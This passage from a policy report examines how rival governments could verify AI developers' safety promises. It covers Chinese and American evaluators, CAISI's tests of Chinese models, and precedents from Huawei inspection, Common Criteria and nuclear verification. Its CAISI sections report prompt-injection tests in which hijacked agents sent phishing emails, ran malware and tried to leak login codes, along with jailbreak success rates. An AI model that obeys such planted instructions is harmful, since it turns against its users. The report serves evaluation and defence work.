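| Industry ministry's research centre | Content, privacy, robustness and similar qualities, once its benchmark is ready | The industry ministry | Not yet clear | An outline of the planned benchmark |
| Cyberspace Administration | Public AI services, mainly for content | A Communist Party commission | Assessments, filings and removal of services | The requirements |
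| Security ministries | Probably hacking and network defences | The party leadership | Compliance with network-security rules | Very little |

### Political direction and bad news

Political pressure on the American center became visible because former officials talked to reporters and members of Congress wrote letters. A foreigner would see far less in China, where party control is part of the ordinary structure. Zhuang Rongwen, who heads the Cyberspace Administration, is also a deputy head of the party's Propaganda Department. Asia Society writes that Xi Jinping's chief of staff, Cai Qi, can follow the agency's work through the party commission above it. Singer and colleagues note that university presidents are generally party officials too, which keeps research in line with national goals. None of this proves that anyone would alter a test result, but an examiner whose superiors wanted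 to suppress a finding would have no opposition legislator to turn to.

The state also has money at stake. Graylin and colleagues report that DeepSeek is now partly state-owned and that central and local governments are seeking shares in AI start-ups. A state laboratory that vouched for DeepSeek would share an owner with the company it inspected. The American government also has a conflict of interest, since it wants its own companies to win, but a less direct one.

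The Chinese bodies have both strengths and gaps in staffing. The Shanghai laboratory's February report names 21 authors, so a foreign developer can look up who did the work. Asia Society doubts that Chinese evaluators have worked as closely inside their country's AI companies as CAISI's testers have in America. It also sees no sign that they have the ties to weapons and security experts that would let them run classified tests. Weaker ties make them less able to judge a model's knowledge of nuclear devices. An American company might also be slightly less worried about letting the evaluators in if it believed they really lacked those ties.

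The Shanghai laboratory has shown that it can give a named Chinese model a bad score, which the company can address by improving the product. Telling Americans that a named Chinese company broke its word would be much harder, because that finding could release American developers from their side of a bargain, and officials would see it as a matter of foreign policy. CAICT's habit of leaving out names suggests that even ordinary bad news about companies is sensitive, though it may simply do so to get companies to volunteer.

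A relying party can't fill the gap from the companies' own publications. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), the California research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and September 15, 2026. It found published safety results for only 31 (3.6%), nine of which had results available by the day of release. It found no safety disclosure at all for 813.

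The companies may have run tests and kept the results private. The count also goes back to a time when few developers anywhere published such tests, and it includes no American companies, so it can't show which country does better. But if the developers had promised to test every model before release, the public record could support that claim for only about one release in a hundred. For the rest, an attestor would have to go into the companies and read their records.

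### Two readings of CnAISDA

Some foreign observers see the network as a channel to people who are truly worried about AI and whom Chinese leaders listen to. Yao told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that humans would be "eliminated" if they did nothing about AI. He and Xue have signed joint warnings with Western scientists. Singer and colleagues thought a 2025 speech by Xi might already reflect the group's influence. Graylin and colleagues report that Xi's remarks on safety at the 2026 World AI Conference went far enough that one leading safety researcher joked about having written them. On this reading, China has chosen to spread the work over specialised bodies, and the lack of a single institute is weak evidence of how seriously it takes the danger.

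The less generous reading is that CnAISDA lets China attend the meetings without burdening its companies. Singer and colleagues, who admire the founders, suspect that the government backed the network mostly because it wanted a part in global discussions. The industry ministry's decision in July 2026 supports this reading. It gave the new benchmark to a centre outside the network, even though it oversees two CnAISDA members, one of which has years of experience in testing models. There may be a bureaucratic reason for that, but if the ministry regarded CnAISDA as the country's safety institute, it would probably have given the network a role.

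The two readings are compatible, since sincere scientists can work in a body that their government values chiefly for diplomacy. The second reading matters more for attestation. Yao's standing could help persuade Chinese officials that a pact was worthwhile, and the network is a sensible place for foreigners to compare test methods and meet the people who run the tests. But an American developer can't learn from his reputation whether Alibaba tested a model in March. On present evidence, the developer should give real weight to the Shanghai laboratory's results on models, which it can check, and very little to a general assurance from CnAISDA about a company's conduct. It would have reason to reconsider if Beijing gave one of the network's members a legal right to see unreleased models and company records, and that member then named a Chinese company that had broken a promise.

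## How to weigh an American finding about a Chinese model

Since September 2025, CAISI has published evaluations of named Chinese models, the American counterpart to the Shanghai laboratory's scores. These evaluations are the best record so far of how CAISI treats a rival country's companies.

### The DeepSeek evaluation of September 2025

DeepSeek surprised the technology industry in January 2025 with R1, an open-weight model that performed well and had cost little to train. On September 30 CAISI published a 69-page comparison of DeepSeek's models with American ones, and NIST summarised it in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. CAISI tested three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) and four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. Some of the benchmarks were public, and CAISI had built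 others with universities and federal agencies.

*DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that the testers ran DeepSeek's published weights themselves instead of using the company's online service. The results therefore describe the model anyone can download. DeepSeek's own app might behave differently if the company adds filters.

The best American model beat DeepSeek's best, V3.1, on almost every benchmark. CAISI republished many of the scores when it evaluated another Chinese model that December. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved.

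| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (hacking) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 |
| Cybench (hacking) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 |
| GPQA (science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 86.2 |
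| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 |

V3.1 came last of these four in hacking, but it narrowly beat Opus 4 in science and clearly beat it in mathematics. It also beat gpt-oss, the only American open-weight model in the comparison, on every test in the table except the two for hacking. CAISI's summary is still accurate, because it compared DeepSeek with whichever American model did best on each test, but that method favours the country with more models.

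CAISI found that one American model, which Ticong identifies as GPT-5-mini, did similar work to DeepSeek's V3.1 for 35% less on average across 13 benchmarks. Ticong explains that DeepSeek's low list prices didn't help much once the testers counted retries and extra steps. This result concerns one American model, so it doesn't show that American models were cheaper in general.

The security results were worse for DeepSeek. CAISI planted malicious instructions in material read by agents, which are models that carry out tasks such as reading a user's email. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely than the American frontier models to follow those instructions. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on login details. Ticong cites one test in which a DeepSeek agent tried to send out two-factor login codes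 37% of the time, compared with 4% for American models. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

Finally, CAISI asked politically sensitive questions and counted how often each model repeated inaccurate or misleading narratives of the Chinese Communist Party. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many as the American ones, though the rates were fairly low. According to Ticong, V3.1 repeated them in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models.

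### The Commerce Secretary's version

Howard Lutnick, whose department employs the testers, introduced the results by saying "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". He added that they showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI itself was more careful. In a disclaimer quoted by MeriTalk, a government technology news site, it said that including models in the evaluation did not "assert their superiority over any other model on any specific task or in general". It also acknowledged known limitations in its measurements.

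Standards agencies routinely issue disclaimers like this, but this one is hard to reconcile with Lutnick's statement. The scores don't support his statement very well either. V3.1 was far behind in hacking and security, close behind in general knowledge, and ahead of one of America's leading models in mathematics.

Some of the slant was in the agency's own announcement, which listed adoption among the areas where DeepSeek lagged. The same announcement reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen nearly 1,000% since January. According to Ticong, V3.1 received 97.5 million queries in its first four weeks on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models. That was about 25% more than the American open-weight model used for comparison received in its first month.

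The evaluation soon had a political use. In Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek*, Representative Darin LaHood hoped it would win votes for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* (2025) overstated the result, reporting that the American models had won every test when CAISI had written "almost every". But it noted that DeepSeek had released a newer model, V3.2-Exp, in the same week, so part of the comparison was already out of date.

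### Objections to the method

The harshest published criticism came from Eric Hartford, a developer who has a stake in open models because he makes models with their refusals removed. *The Demonization of DeepSeek* (Hartford, 2025) called the evaluation a political "hit piece". His objections vary a good deal in quality.

Hartford is right that CAISI presented no evidence of a backdoor or spyware in DeepSeek's weights. A model that attackers can easily hijack is a weak product, but not necessarily one that serves China. He also complains that the evaluation conflated two risks. DeepSeek's app sends users' messages to servers in China, but running the downloaded weights sends nothing there. CAISI tested the downloaded weights, so its results apply to people who run the model that way, but Lutnick's warning about "foreign AI" didn't distinguish them from people who use the app.

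Another fair complaint is that CAISI looked for Chinese political bias in American and Chinese models but did not look for American bias in either, so the test could embarrass only one side. CAISI was following the AI Action Plan, which had asked for a study of Party talking points. The State and Commerce departments were also running a similar exercise. According to a memo seen by Reuters and described in The Standard's *US scrutinizes Chinese AI for ideological bias memo shows*, officials gave Chinese models standard lists of questions and scored how closely the answers followed the Party's line.

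CAISI did compare DeepSeek with another open model, gpt-oss, so Hartford is wrong that it compared none. But a single American open model is weak evidence for whether poor security is specific to DeepSeek or common to open models. Hartford also objects that outsiders cannot reproduce results from CAISI's private benchmarks. This is his most important point for attestation, and CAISI's next evaluation of DeepSeek shows that there are good arguments on both sides.

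### The later evaluations

In December 2025, CAISI reported on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking. It judged Kimi the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, but behind the leading American models. In the published table, Kimi scored 93.1% on SMT 2025, higher than any American model listed, but CAISI left this out of its key findings. CAISI also repeated the test of political narratives with more questions, and Kimi agreed with about 26% of Party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English.

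The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro that CAISI (2026) published on May 1 was much more technical. It contained neither a statement from Lutnick nor the word "adversary", and it covered only capability and cost. Its main finding was that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier.

To get that figure, CAISI borrowed a method from school testing. Each model $i$ has an ability $\theta_i$, each task $j$ has a difficulty $\delta_j$, and the chance that the model solves the task is

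$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}$$

CAISI used the results of 35 models to estimate each model's ability and each task's difficulty, then put the abilities on a scale where every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro had an even chance of solving, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%. The American model closest to V4 Pro was GPT-5, which was then about eight months old.

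DeepSeek's technical report had put V4 Pro level with American models that were only two months old. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's result on one science benchmark, GPQA-Diamond, and didn't accuse the company of inventing its scores. It attributed the difference between its assessment and DeepSeek's to the choice of tests. V4 Pro was 5 percentage points behind Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified, which is public, and 16 points behind on PortBench, a programming test that CAISI wrote and keeps private.

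Keeping a test private stops developers from training their models on the questions, but a private test could also suit American models in ways outsiders can't see. CAISI said it had fixed its set of benchmarks before it saw the results, which would rule out picking the ones that made DeepSeek look bad. A Chinese reader has to take that on trust, but CAISI could remove the need by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the tests in advance and later using it to prove that it had not changed them.

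The weighting also matters because CAISI gave each of five subjects an equal share of the total but tested abstract reasoning with just one benchmark, ARC-AGI-2. V4 Pro solved 46% of it and Opus 4.6 solved 63%, so a single weak result affected a fifth of V4 Pro's score.

V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American competitor, on five of seven benchmarks. Across all seven, it ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. CAISI published this result among its key findings, although Lutnick's department had advertised the opposite result in September.

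CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) has the most even tone. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, and similar in overall ability to an American model six months older. Testers failed to hijack it with any of 31 publicly known attacks. It also held out longer than other open-weight models against attacks that an automated system had tailored to it, though not as long as the closed American models. It refused most openly malicious hacking requests, even with a jailbreak. But it refused none of ten tasks that asked for working attacks on software without stating a malicious purpose, and it answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did.

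The testers took care to test GLM-5.2 fairly. They used Z.ai's recommended settings, including a prompt that raised the model's mathematics scores by 5% to 10%, and reproduced two of the company's published results to check that they had set the model up correctly. However, the security tests favoured the American models, which ran with the extra filters their developers put around them, while GLM-5.2 ran without any. That comparison is fair for a business that plans to download GLM-5.2 and run it as it is, but it would be unfair to Z.ai's own service. CAISI warned that tests of that service might give different results.

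The joint British and American assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3, also from July, covered only hacking. UK AISI and CAISI had the model attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. On average it reached step 17, against 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It completed the attack once in ten attempts. The institutes labelled the results preliminary and gave K3's overall hacking score a wide margin of error because the score rested on a single benchmark. Lutnick was as partisan in his posts as before, using the assessment to announce that K3 "remains behind America's leading frontier AI models".

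By the summer of 2026, the testers had changed their language considerably, but the politicians had not. CAISI had also dropped the political questions by May, before the pause in its public reports.

### What others can repeat

Anyone with enough computing power can download these Chinese models and run the public benchmarks on them, so CAISI would risk being caught if it published a false score on SWE-bench Verified. But outsiders can't repeat PortBench, the political questions, or the hijacking and safeguard tests that CAISI wrote for GLM-5.2 unless CAISI shares them.

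The American results in each comparison are also harder to check, because CAISI ran its July capability tests on versions of the closed American models with their outer safeguards switched off.

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) also measured that gap. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 performed like Opus 4.6, which had come out four months earlier. CAISI had matched its hacking ability to the same model, using different tests. On longer attacks in simulated networks, UK AISI found GLM-5.2 closer to a model nearly seven months older, so any bias CAISI had about hacking did not lead it to exaggerate China's lag. UK AISI also confirmed that V4 Pro was cheap, estimating that a full network attack cost $1.19 with V4 Pro and about $85 with Opus 4.5.

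Because the two institutes work together closely, a source outside government is useful. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one index. On that index, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023 (range: four to 14). But Epoch AI (2026) puts the average gap between the best open-weight models and the best closed ones at four months since January 2026. CAISI's figure for V4 Pro is twice that, at eight months. CAISI's private tests may have exposed weaknesses that public benchmarks miss, or its mix of subjects may have put DeepSeek at a disadvantage, but the published figures aren't enough to tell which.

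Small discrepancies are also worth questioning. CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on ExploitBench, a public test of building attacks on software. Two weeks later, the joint assessment reported 24% for the same model on the same benchmark, without explaining the difference. Nothing important depended on those 2.6 points, but under a pact with a fixed threshold they could determine whether a company had kept its promise.

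Headlines are the least reliable part of the record. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* presented the V4 Pro result as a sign that China was losing ground. But CAISI had written that the American lead tends to be about eight months, and the British found that the gap in hacking had narrowed.

### DeepSeek's promises

None of these evaluations tested whether a company had kept a safety commitment, such as the industry commitments DeepSeek signed in December 2024. A jailbreaking rate of 94% doesn't show whether DeepSeek broke its promise to test its models, since the company could have found the problem in testing and released R1-0528 anyway.

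DeepSeek has also made factual statements about its conduct. The *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, from CRFM, a Stanford University centre that studies large AI models, quotes the company as saying it did not intentionally include synthetic data generated by OpenAI in the final phase of a model's initial training. A rival might badly want to know whether this is true, but the answer is in DeepSeek's training records.

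CAISI came closest to checking a company's claims when it reproduced the benchmark scores that DeepSeek and Z.ai had published, and those checks supported the companies. It also noted that Z.ai had published no results of its own for hacking, agent security or safeguards. This is at least a fact about Z.ai's conduct, though the company could have run such tests and kept them private.

The White House has gone further and accused the Chinese company Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand and on data illicitly obtained from American laboratories, Chris McGuire reports in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. CAISI's hacking tests can't confirm where Moonshot trained the model. Readers have to decide how much to believe the accusation, given that the American government gains by making it.

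### How much to believe a partial attestor

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives a way to think about this. Suppose a relying party believes there is a 70% chance that a developer kept its promise. The developer's home institute then investigates. It clears 98% of developers that complied, and because it is lenient with its own country's companies, it also clears 60% of those that did not. These rates are invented, like all the others in this example. If the home institute clears the developer, the chance that the developer complied is

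$$\frac{0.70 \times 0.98}{0.70 \times 0.98 + 0.30 \times 0.60} \approx 79\%$$

The favourable finding raises the relying party's confidence by only nine percentage points. The institute would clear about 87 of every 100 such developers, including 18 that had broken their promise.

Now suppose the rival institute investigates instead. It is suspicious and clears only 70% of the developers that complied, but it also clears just 5% of those that did not. Its favourable finding gives

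$$\frac{0.70 \times 0.70}{0.70 \times 0.70 + 0.30 \times 0.05} \approx 97\%$$

The rival's accusations are much weaker evidence, because it accuses 30% of developers that did nothing wrong as well as 95% of violators. An adverse finding raises the chance of a violation from 30% to about 58%. That justifies demanding the evidence, but a relying party that abandoned the pact immediately would be reacting to a false alarm about four times in ten.

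If the two institutes investigate independently, the relying party can multiply their rates. The table gives the result for each finding and for two combinations.

| Finding | How often, if the developer complied | How often, if it did not | Chance that it complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home institute clears | 98% | 60% | 79% |
| Rival institute clears | 70% | 5% | 97% |
| Home institute accuses | 2% | 40% | 10% |
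| Rival institute accuses | 30% | 95% | 42% |
| Both clear | 68.6% | 3% | 98% |
| Home clears, rival accuses | 29.4% | 57% | 55% |

Once the rival institute has cleared the developer, a favourable finding from the home institute adds almost nothing, raising the chance only from 97% to 98%. If the two disagree in the expected way, with the home institute clearing the developer and the rival accusing it, the relying party's confidence falls to 55%, lower than it was at the start. An accusation by the home institute is close to decisive.

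### Findings against interest

A finding is most persuasive when the institute that made it would have preferred not to. An institute would rather not accuse a company from its own country or clear a competitor from a rival one, so when it does either, the evidence was probably strong.

Economists have studied a similar problem since 1982, when Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published *Strategic Information Transmission*. In their main example, an informed party knows a number between 0 and 1 and tells a listener something about it. The listener tries to guess the number, but the informed party wants the guess to be too high. The informed party can say anything without penalty, and the listener can't check it. If the informed party wants the guess to be 0.1 above the truth, the listener can't trust a precise statement, because the informed party would always exaggerate. At most, the informed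 party can credibly convey whether the number is below or above 0.3. If the informed party wants the guess to be 0.25 or more above the truth, it can't credibly convey anything.

In this example, the message "below 0.3" goes against the speaker's interest and is also more precise, because it narrows the number to a range of 0.3 instead of 0.7. The theory also explains why people who rely on a biased attestor shouldn't expect it to draw fine distinctions. A home institute's rating of "94% compliant" may mean no more than "not terrible".

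The model assumes that the listener can't check anything, which is roughly true when an institute vouches for a company's conduct without giving evidence. But a Chinese laboratory can repeat some tests of published weights, so CAISI's public benchmark scores are credible even where they suit Washington.

When nobody can repeat a result, the relying party should consider whom it helps. CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 resisted every public hijacking attack is strong evidence, even though the test was private, because it favors Z.ai, a developer from a rival country. CAISI's finding that DeepSeek's models echoed Chinese Communist Party narratives is weaker evidence, because the US government had asked for that study.

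The attestor's interest isn't always obvious, though. Commerce Secretary Lutnick wants Chinese models to look weak. Khanna's letter used the estimate that China was only three to six months behind to argue that CAISI needed a permanent director and should publish more. An institute that wants a bigger budget has a reason to make foreign models look dangerous, and therefore capable. So a finding that a Chinese model is very good at hacking may go against Lutnick's interest but serve the people who ran the test. An institute could also publish minor findings in a rival's favour to build credibility, then use it to make one false accusation that mattered.

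### Where the sums fail

The calculation for two institutes works only if each reaches its finding independently. Suppose one violator in five shows both institutes the same false records, and both clear it as a result. With the other rates unchanged, the chance of compliance after two favourable findings falls from 98% to 88%, so the chance that the developer cheated rises from about one in 50 to about one in eight.

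CAISI and a Chinese institute might also agree to go easy on each other's companies. The rival institute would then start to behave like a home institute. If it cleared 95% of compliant developers and 50% of violators, a developer it cleared would have an 82% chance of being compliant, not 97%. A relying party that didn't know about the deal would go on using the higher figure.

Open bargaining between the governments would do even more damage. Before a summit, both governments might want every developer cleared. During a trade dispute, either might hold back a favourable finding until it got something in return. The rates would change with the state of the talks, so past findings would be a poor guide to future ones.

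Even without a deal, nobody knows how often CAISI would accuse a Chinese company rightly or wrongly, because it has never had to decide whether one kept a promise. Its evaluations suggest that its testers are willing to report results that favour a Chinese model, which is a reason to expect fewer false accusations. But the evaluations don't show how often CAISI's superiors would let it clear a Chinese company when an American competitor wanted an excuse to drop its own safeguards.

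## Lessons from Huawei, certified software and nuclear inspection

Outside AI, governments have inspected foreign companies, and even rival states, for decades. The closest precedent is in Britain, where security-cleared staff in Banbury, Oxfordshire, began examining telephone-network equipment from the Chinese company Huawei in 2010. A board led by the country's cyber-security agency published assessments of their work.

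### An inspectorate that Huawei paid for

Huawei became a major supplier in Britain after 2004, when it won a contract to upgrade BT's network. The government feared that the equipment might expose the country's networks to spying or sabotage. In 2010 the government and Huawei agreed on safeguards, and the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened that November.

The centre was formally part of Huawei, which employed its staff and paid all its costs, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *1st Annual Report* (2015). But the staff had to be British nationals with Developed Vetting, a security clearance that GCHQ sponsored, and their primary obligation was to meet GCHQ's requirements. The managing director until 2015 had spent 40 years at GCHQ. Both organisations took part in choosing his successor. Huawei drafted the job description, a GCHQ official chaired the interviews, and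 Huawei's headquarters in Shenzhen ratified the choice.

In 2013 a parliamentary committee asked for stronger oversight, and early the next year the government created the board. Ciaran Martin, GCHQ's head of cyber security, who later ran the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), chaired it. A Huawei executive was deputy chair, and most other members were officials. The board worked by consensus, but GCHQ could decide any disagreement.

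Each year the board also had the accounting firm Ernst & Young check whether Huawei's headquarters was interfering. The government paid for this audit, which covered the centre's budget, hiring, purchasing, test plans and reporting, and whether Huawei had supplied what the centre asked for. The auditors found small problems that could have grown. For instance, Huawei's British managers had been setting the inspectors' bonuses without consulting the centre's management. The audit for 2020, described in the board's *Annual Report 2021*, found that Huawei had let its letter delegating control of money and hiring lapse on December 21 and replaced it late.

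The audit covered only the centre's independence from Huawei, and nobody audited its independence from the British government, which would have mattered more to a Chinese company.

### What the staff could inspect

The inspectors had access to Huawei's products, source code and engineers. In a "product evaluation" they tested one piece of equipment in isolation, largely with automated tools. In a "solution evaluation" they rebuilt part of a telephone company's network in the laboratory, with its real settings where possible, and attacked it. The centre completed five product and four solution evaluations in 2014, when it had 25 staff. In 2019, with 39 staff, it completed 42 product and four solution evaluations.

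Recruitment was slow, partly because of the vetting. The board's *Annual Report 2016* recorded 359 applications between April and December 2015, which led to eight hires.

When the inspectors found a flaw, they normally told the NCSC, the affected telephone companies and Huawei at the same time. If a flaw was serious enough to matter nationally, they could delay giving Huawei the full details until British operators had protected their networks. According to the board's *Annual Report 2020*, this happened in 2019. The delay made sense for Britain, but it meant that a branch of GCHQ knew how to attack Huawei's equipment before Huawei had the full details of the flaw.

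### From "sufficiently mitigated" to "limited assurance"

In 2015, 2016 and 2017, the HCSEC Oversight Board concluded that the centre had met its obligation to provide assurance that the risks from Huawei's equipment were "sufficiently mitigated". In its *Annual Report 2018*, the board said for the first time that it could give "only limited assurance". It repeated that verdict in its *Annual Report 2019*, adding that Huawei had made no material progress, and again in 2020. In 2021 it praised Huawei for fixing several faults but found no overall improvement in the quality of the company's software.

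A major reason for the change was that the inspectors couldn't show that the equipment ran the code they had read. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a program called a compiler turns it into a binary, which the equipment runs. A company could show inspectors clean source code and install a binary made from different code. To rule this out, an inspector compiles the source code independently and compares the result with the installed binary.

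The centre could not do this reliably because Huawei's build process did not produce consistent results. Some of its tools could give different outputs from the same input, and the build machines contained leftovers from earlier builds. Huawei had also been sending the centre only part of its source code. When it resent the code in 2017, every package contained more than before.

The board had already described both problems in its 2017 report but still gave a favourable verdict that year. So for its first several years, the centre examined code that nobody had matched to the software running in British networks, and the board was slow to reflect this in its verdict. Progress afterwards was modest. By early 2018 the centre could rebuild one product, but no telephone company could install that version. By the end of 2019 the centre had matched eight builds.

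The inspectors also found several hundred vulnerabilities and other faults in 2018. The NCSC attributed these to poor engineering and did not believe the Chinese state had caused them. Huawei's *Media Statement Regarding the 2019 HCSEC Oversight Board Report* called the findings "vital input" for a $2 billion programme to improve its software. The board replied, in effect, that it had seen a budget for the programme but no detailed plan.

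The adverse verdicts are credible partly because Huawei's representatives on the board agreed to them. The board approved these reports unanimously and published its full analysis, with no secret annex. Inspected companies rarely endorse findings against themselves, but Huawei did so for several years while it was trying to keep its British customers.

### Why Britain removed Huawei anyway

The limited-assurance verdicts did not lead to a ban. In January 2020, after two of them, ministers excluded Huawei from the most sensitive parts of the 5G network but let it supply up to 35% of the access network, which connects phones and other devices to the masts.

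On May 15 the United States tightened its sanctions. Suppliers anywhere now needed an American licence to send Huawei chips of its own design if they had used controlled American technology to make them. The NCSC expected Huawei to redesign its equipment with unfamiliar parts, which would be hard to check. The American rule also limited what the British inspectors could examine. Their centre belonged to Huawei's British subsidiary, which was on the US Entity List, so the NCSC understood that Huawei could no longer send the centre the affected equipment or designs.

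On July 14 ministers banned purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment from the end of the year and ordered all of the company's 5G equipment removed by the end of 2027. The UK government's *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027* presented this as a response to the sanctions. The oversight board said it had no input into the decision.

The timing supports the government's explanation, because the sanctions were new and the centre's findings had barely changed since January. The findings still played a supporting part, because the NCSC doubted that Huawei could redesign its products safely and cited the company's software engineering record, which the centre had documented.

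Politics probably explains some of the rest. The NCSC's analysis recommended against using redesigned 5G equipment but would have left the 5G equipment already installed in place under the existing safeguards. It also concluded that removing Huawei from all fixed and mobile networks would be more dangerous than leaving it there. Ministers went further when they set a date for removing the installed 5G equipment. *The U.K. is finally banning Huawei's 5G equipment* (Meyer, 2020) describes pressure from Washington and from the governing party's own MPs. Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations also mentions the pandemic and China's crackdown in Hong Kong.

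AI developers deciding whether to admit foreign inspectors would probably consider that ten years of cooperation did not protect Huawei's market. The case also shows governments would risk relying on inspectors whose work a third country could stop. Huawei and the NCSC moved the centre into a separate company in November 2020 to escape the American listing, but the decision on 5G had been made four months earlier.

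### Code that people can read, and models that they can't

Checking that the inspected product is the one in use should be easier with AI in one respect, because a model's weights are a file and a short cryptographic fingerprint can show whether two copies are identical. But Huawei's equipment sat in British networks, where its customers could examine the installed software, whereas a closed AI model runs on the developer's own computers. The inspector would have to establish which file the developer was using there to serve customers. The developer can also change the instructions and classifiers around the model without altering the file. Even Huawei's equipment varied more than expected. In 2019, four British operators used five versions of the same 5G base station, and the centre had to analyse each one.

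A fingerprint also can't connect a model to its training records. The inspectors could at least try to rebuild Huawei's software from its source code, but repeating a large training run would cost about as much as the original and probably wouldn't produce identical weights.

Source code is also easier to inspect because a skilled reader can find a dangerous instruction in it. Nobody can do that with the billions of numbers in a large model, so examiners depend on tests of its behaviour. They also have less time, because AI developers release new models every few months, whereas the NCSC aimed to have each relevant Huawei product evaluated every two years.

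### Certificates that about 30 countries accept

The Huawei centre worked for one country. A company that sells secure software in 30 countries would rather not go through 30 inspections, and governments have partly solved that problem with the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products. It works as follows:

1. The developer writes a "security target", a document that states what the product is supposed to protect against.
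2. A licensed laboratory, usually paid by the developer, tests the product against that document.
3. A national certification body reviews the laboratory's work and issues a certificate.
4. The other members of the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement accept the certificate without repeating the tests.

The arrangement began in 1998 with the United States, Canada, Britain, France and Germany and has grown to about 30 members. Some members issue certificates, while others only accept them. The issuers often have ties to intelligence agencies. The NSA runs the American scheme, and the Spanish scheme belongs to Spain's intelligence service. Members accept these agencies' certificates partly because the standard is public and partly because experts from other members periodically review each certification body.

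Members also limit which certificates they accept. The standard has seven evaluation assurance levels, from EAL1, a basic check that the product works as described, to EAL7, which requires mathematical proof about its design. Members used to recognise certificates up to EAL4. Since 2014 they have generally recognised them only up to EAL2, and have gone higher only for products tested against requirements that members wrote together. The laboratory examines source code at EAL4 but doesn't have to at EAL2, so general recognition doesn't cover the kind of inspection that the Huawei centre carried out. A member can also refuse a certificate when a product will protect classified information.

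A smaller group of European states went further and recognised one another's certificates for smart cards and similar devices at the highest levels of assurance. Closer partners accept more on trust, but rivals can still belong to the same arrangement. India issues certificates under the worldwide arrangement, and Pakistan has joined as a country that accepts them.

China is not a member of the arrangement, although it has adopted the same standard as a national one and certifies products at home. Huawei has obtained certificates for its products from European members instead. So a Chinese company can pass an inspection that the members trust, but the arrangement doesn't recognize a Chinese agency's certificates. Whether China was unwilling to join or unwelcome, its absence shows that a common testing standard isn't enough to make governments accept one another's inspectors. The same may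 be true of AI tests shared by American and Chinese institutes.

The arrangement is a reasonable precedent for accepting another country's evaluation of a published AI model, if the evaluation is only modestly deep, but a poor one for attesting to a developer's conduct. A certificate applies to a particular version of a product in a stated configuration. Obtaining one often takes many months, by which time an AI developer may have replaced the model. The developer also writes the security target, so it can get a product certified by promising little.

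### Measuring each other's bombs

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, the force of 150,000 tonnes of TNT. Washington later accused Moscow of probably exceeding the limit. Its evidence came from seismic waves, and their strength depends on the rock as well as on the bomb. Seismologists have used these approximate formulas for the magnitude $m$ of an explosion of $Y$ kilotons at each country's main test site:

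$$m = 3.92 + 0.81 \log_{10} Y \quad \text{(Nevada)}$$

$$m = 4.45 + 0.75 \log_{10} Y \quad \text{(Semipalatinsk, Kazakhstan)}$$

A nuclear test that registered magnitude 6.1 would have a yield of about 490 kilotons in Nevada but only about 160 in Kazakhstan, because the rock under Nevada absorbs more of the energy. An analyst who applied the Nevada formula to a Soviet test of that magnitude would mistake a marginal violation, or none at all, for a flagrant one.

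The two governments tackled the dispute with the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which each measured a nuclear explosion on the other's territory:

1. In January, scientists from each side visited the other's test site.
2. At the end of May, the foreign ministers signed an agreement that fixed the procedures and equipment.
3. The host drilled a hole for the bomb and another a few metres away, and the visitors lowered a measuring cable into the ground.
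4. The Americans set off their bomb in Nevada on August 17, and the Soviets set off theirs at Semipalatinsk on September 14.
5. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread. Electrical pulses showed how quickly the cable was getting shorter, which gave the speed of the shock wave and so the size of the explosion.
6. Both sides also recorded the seismic waves, so that they could compare the two methods and calibrate their distant instruments.

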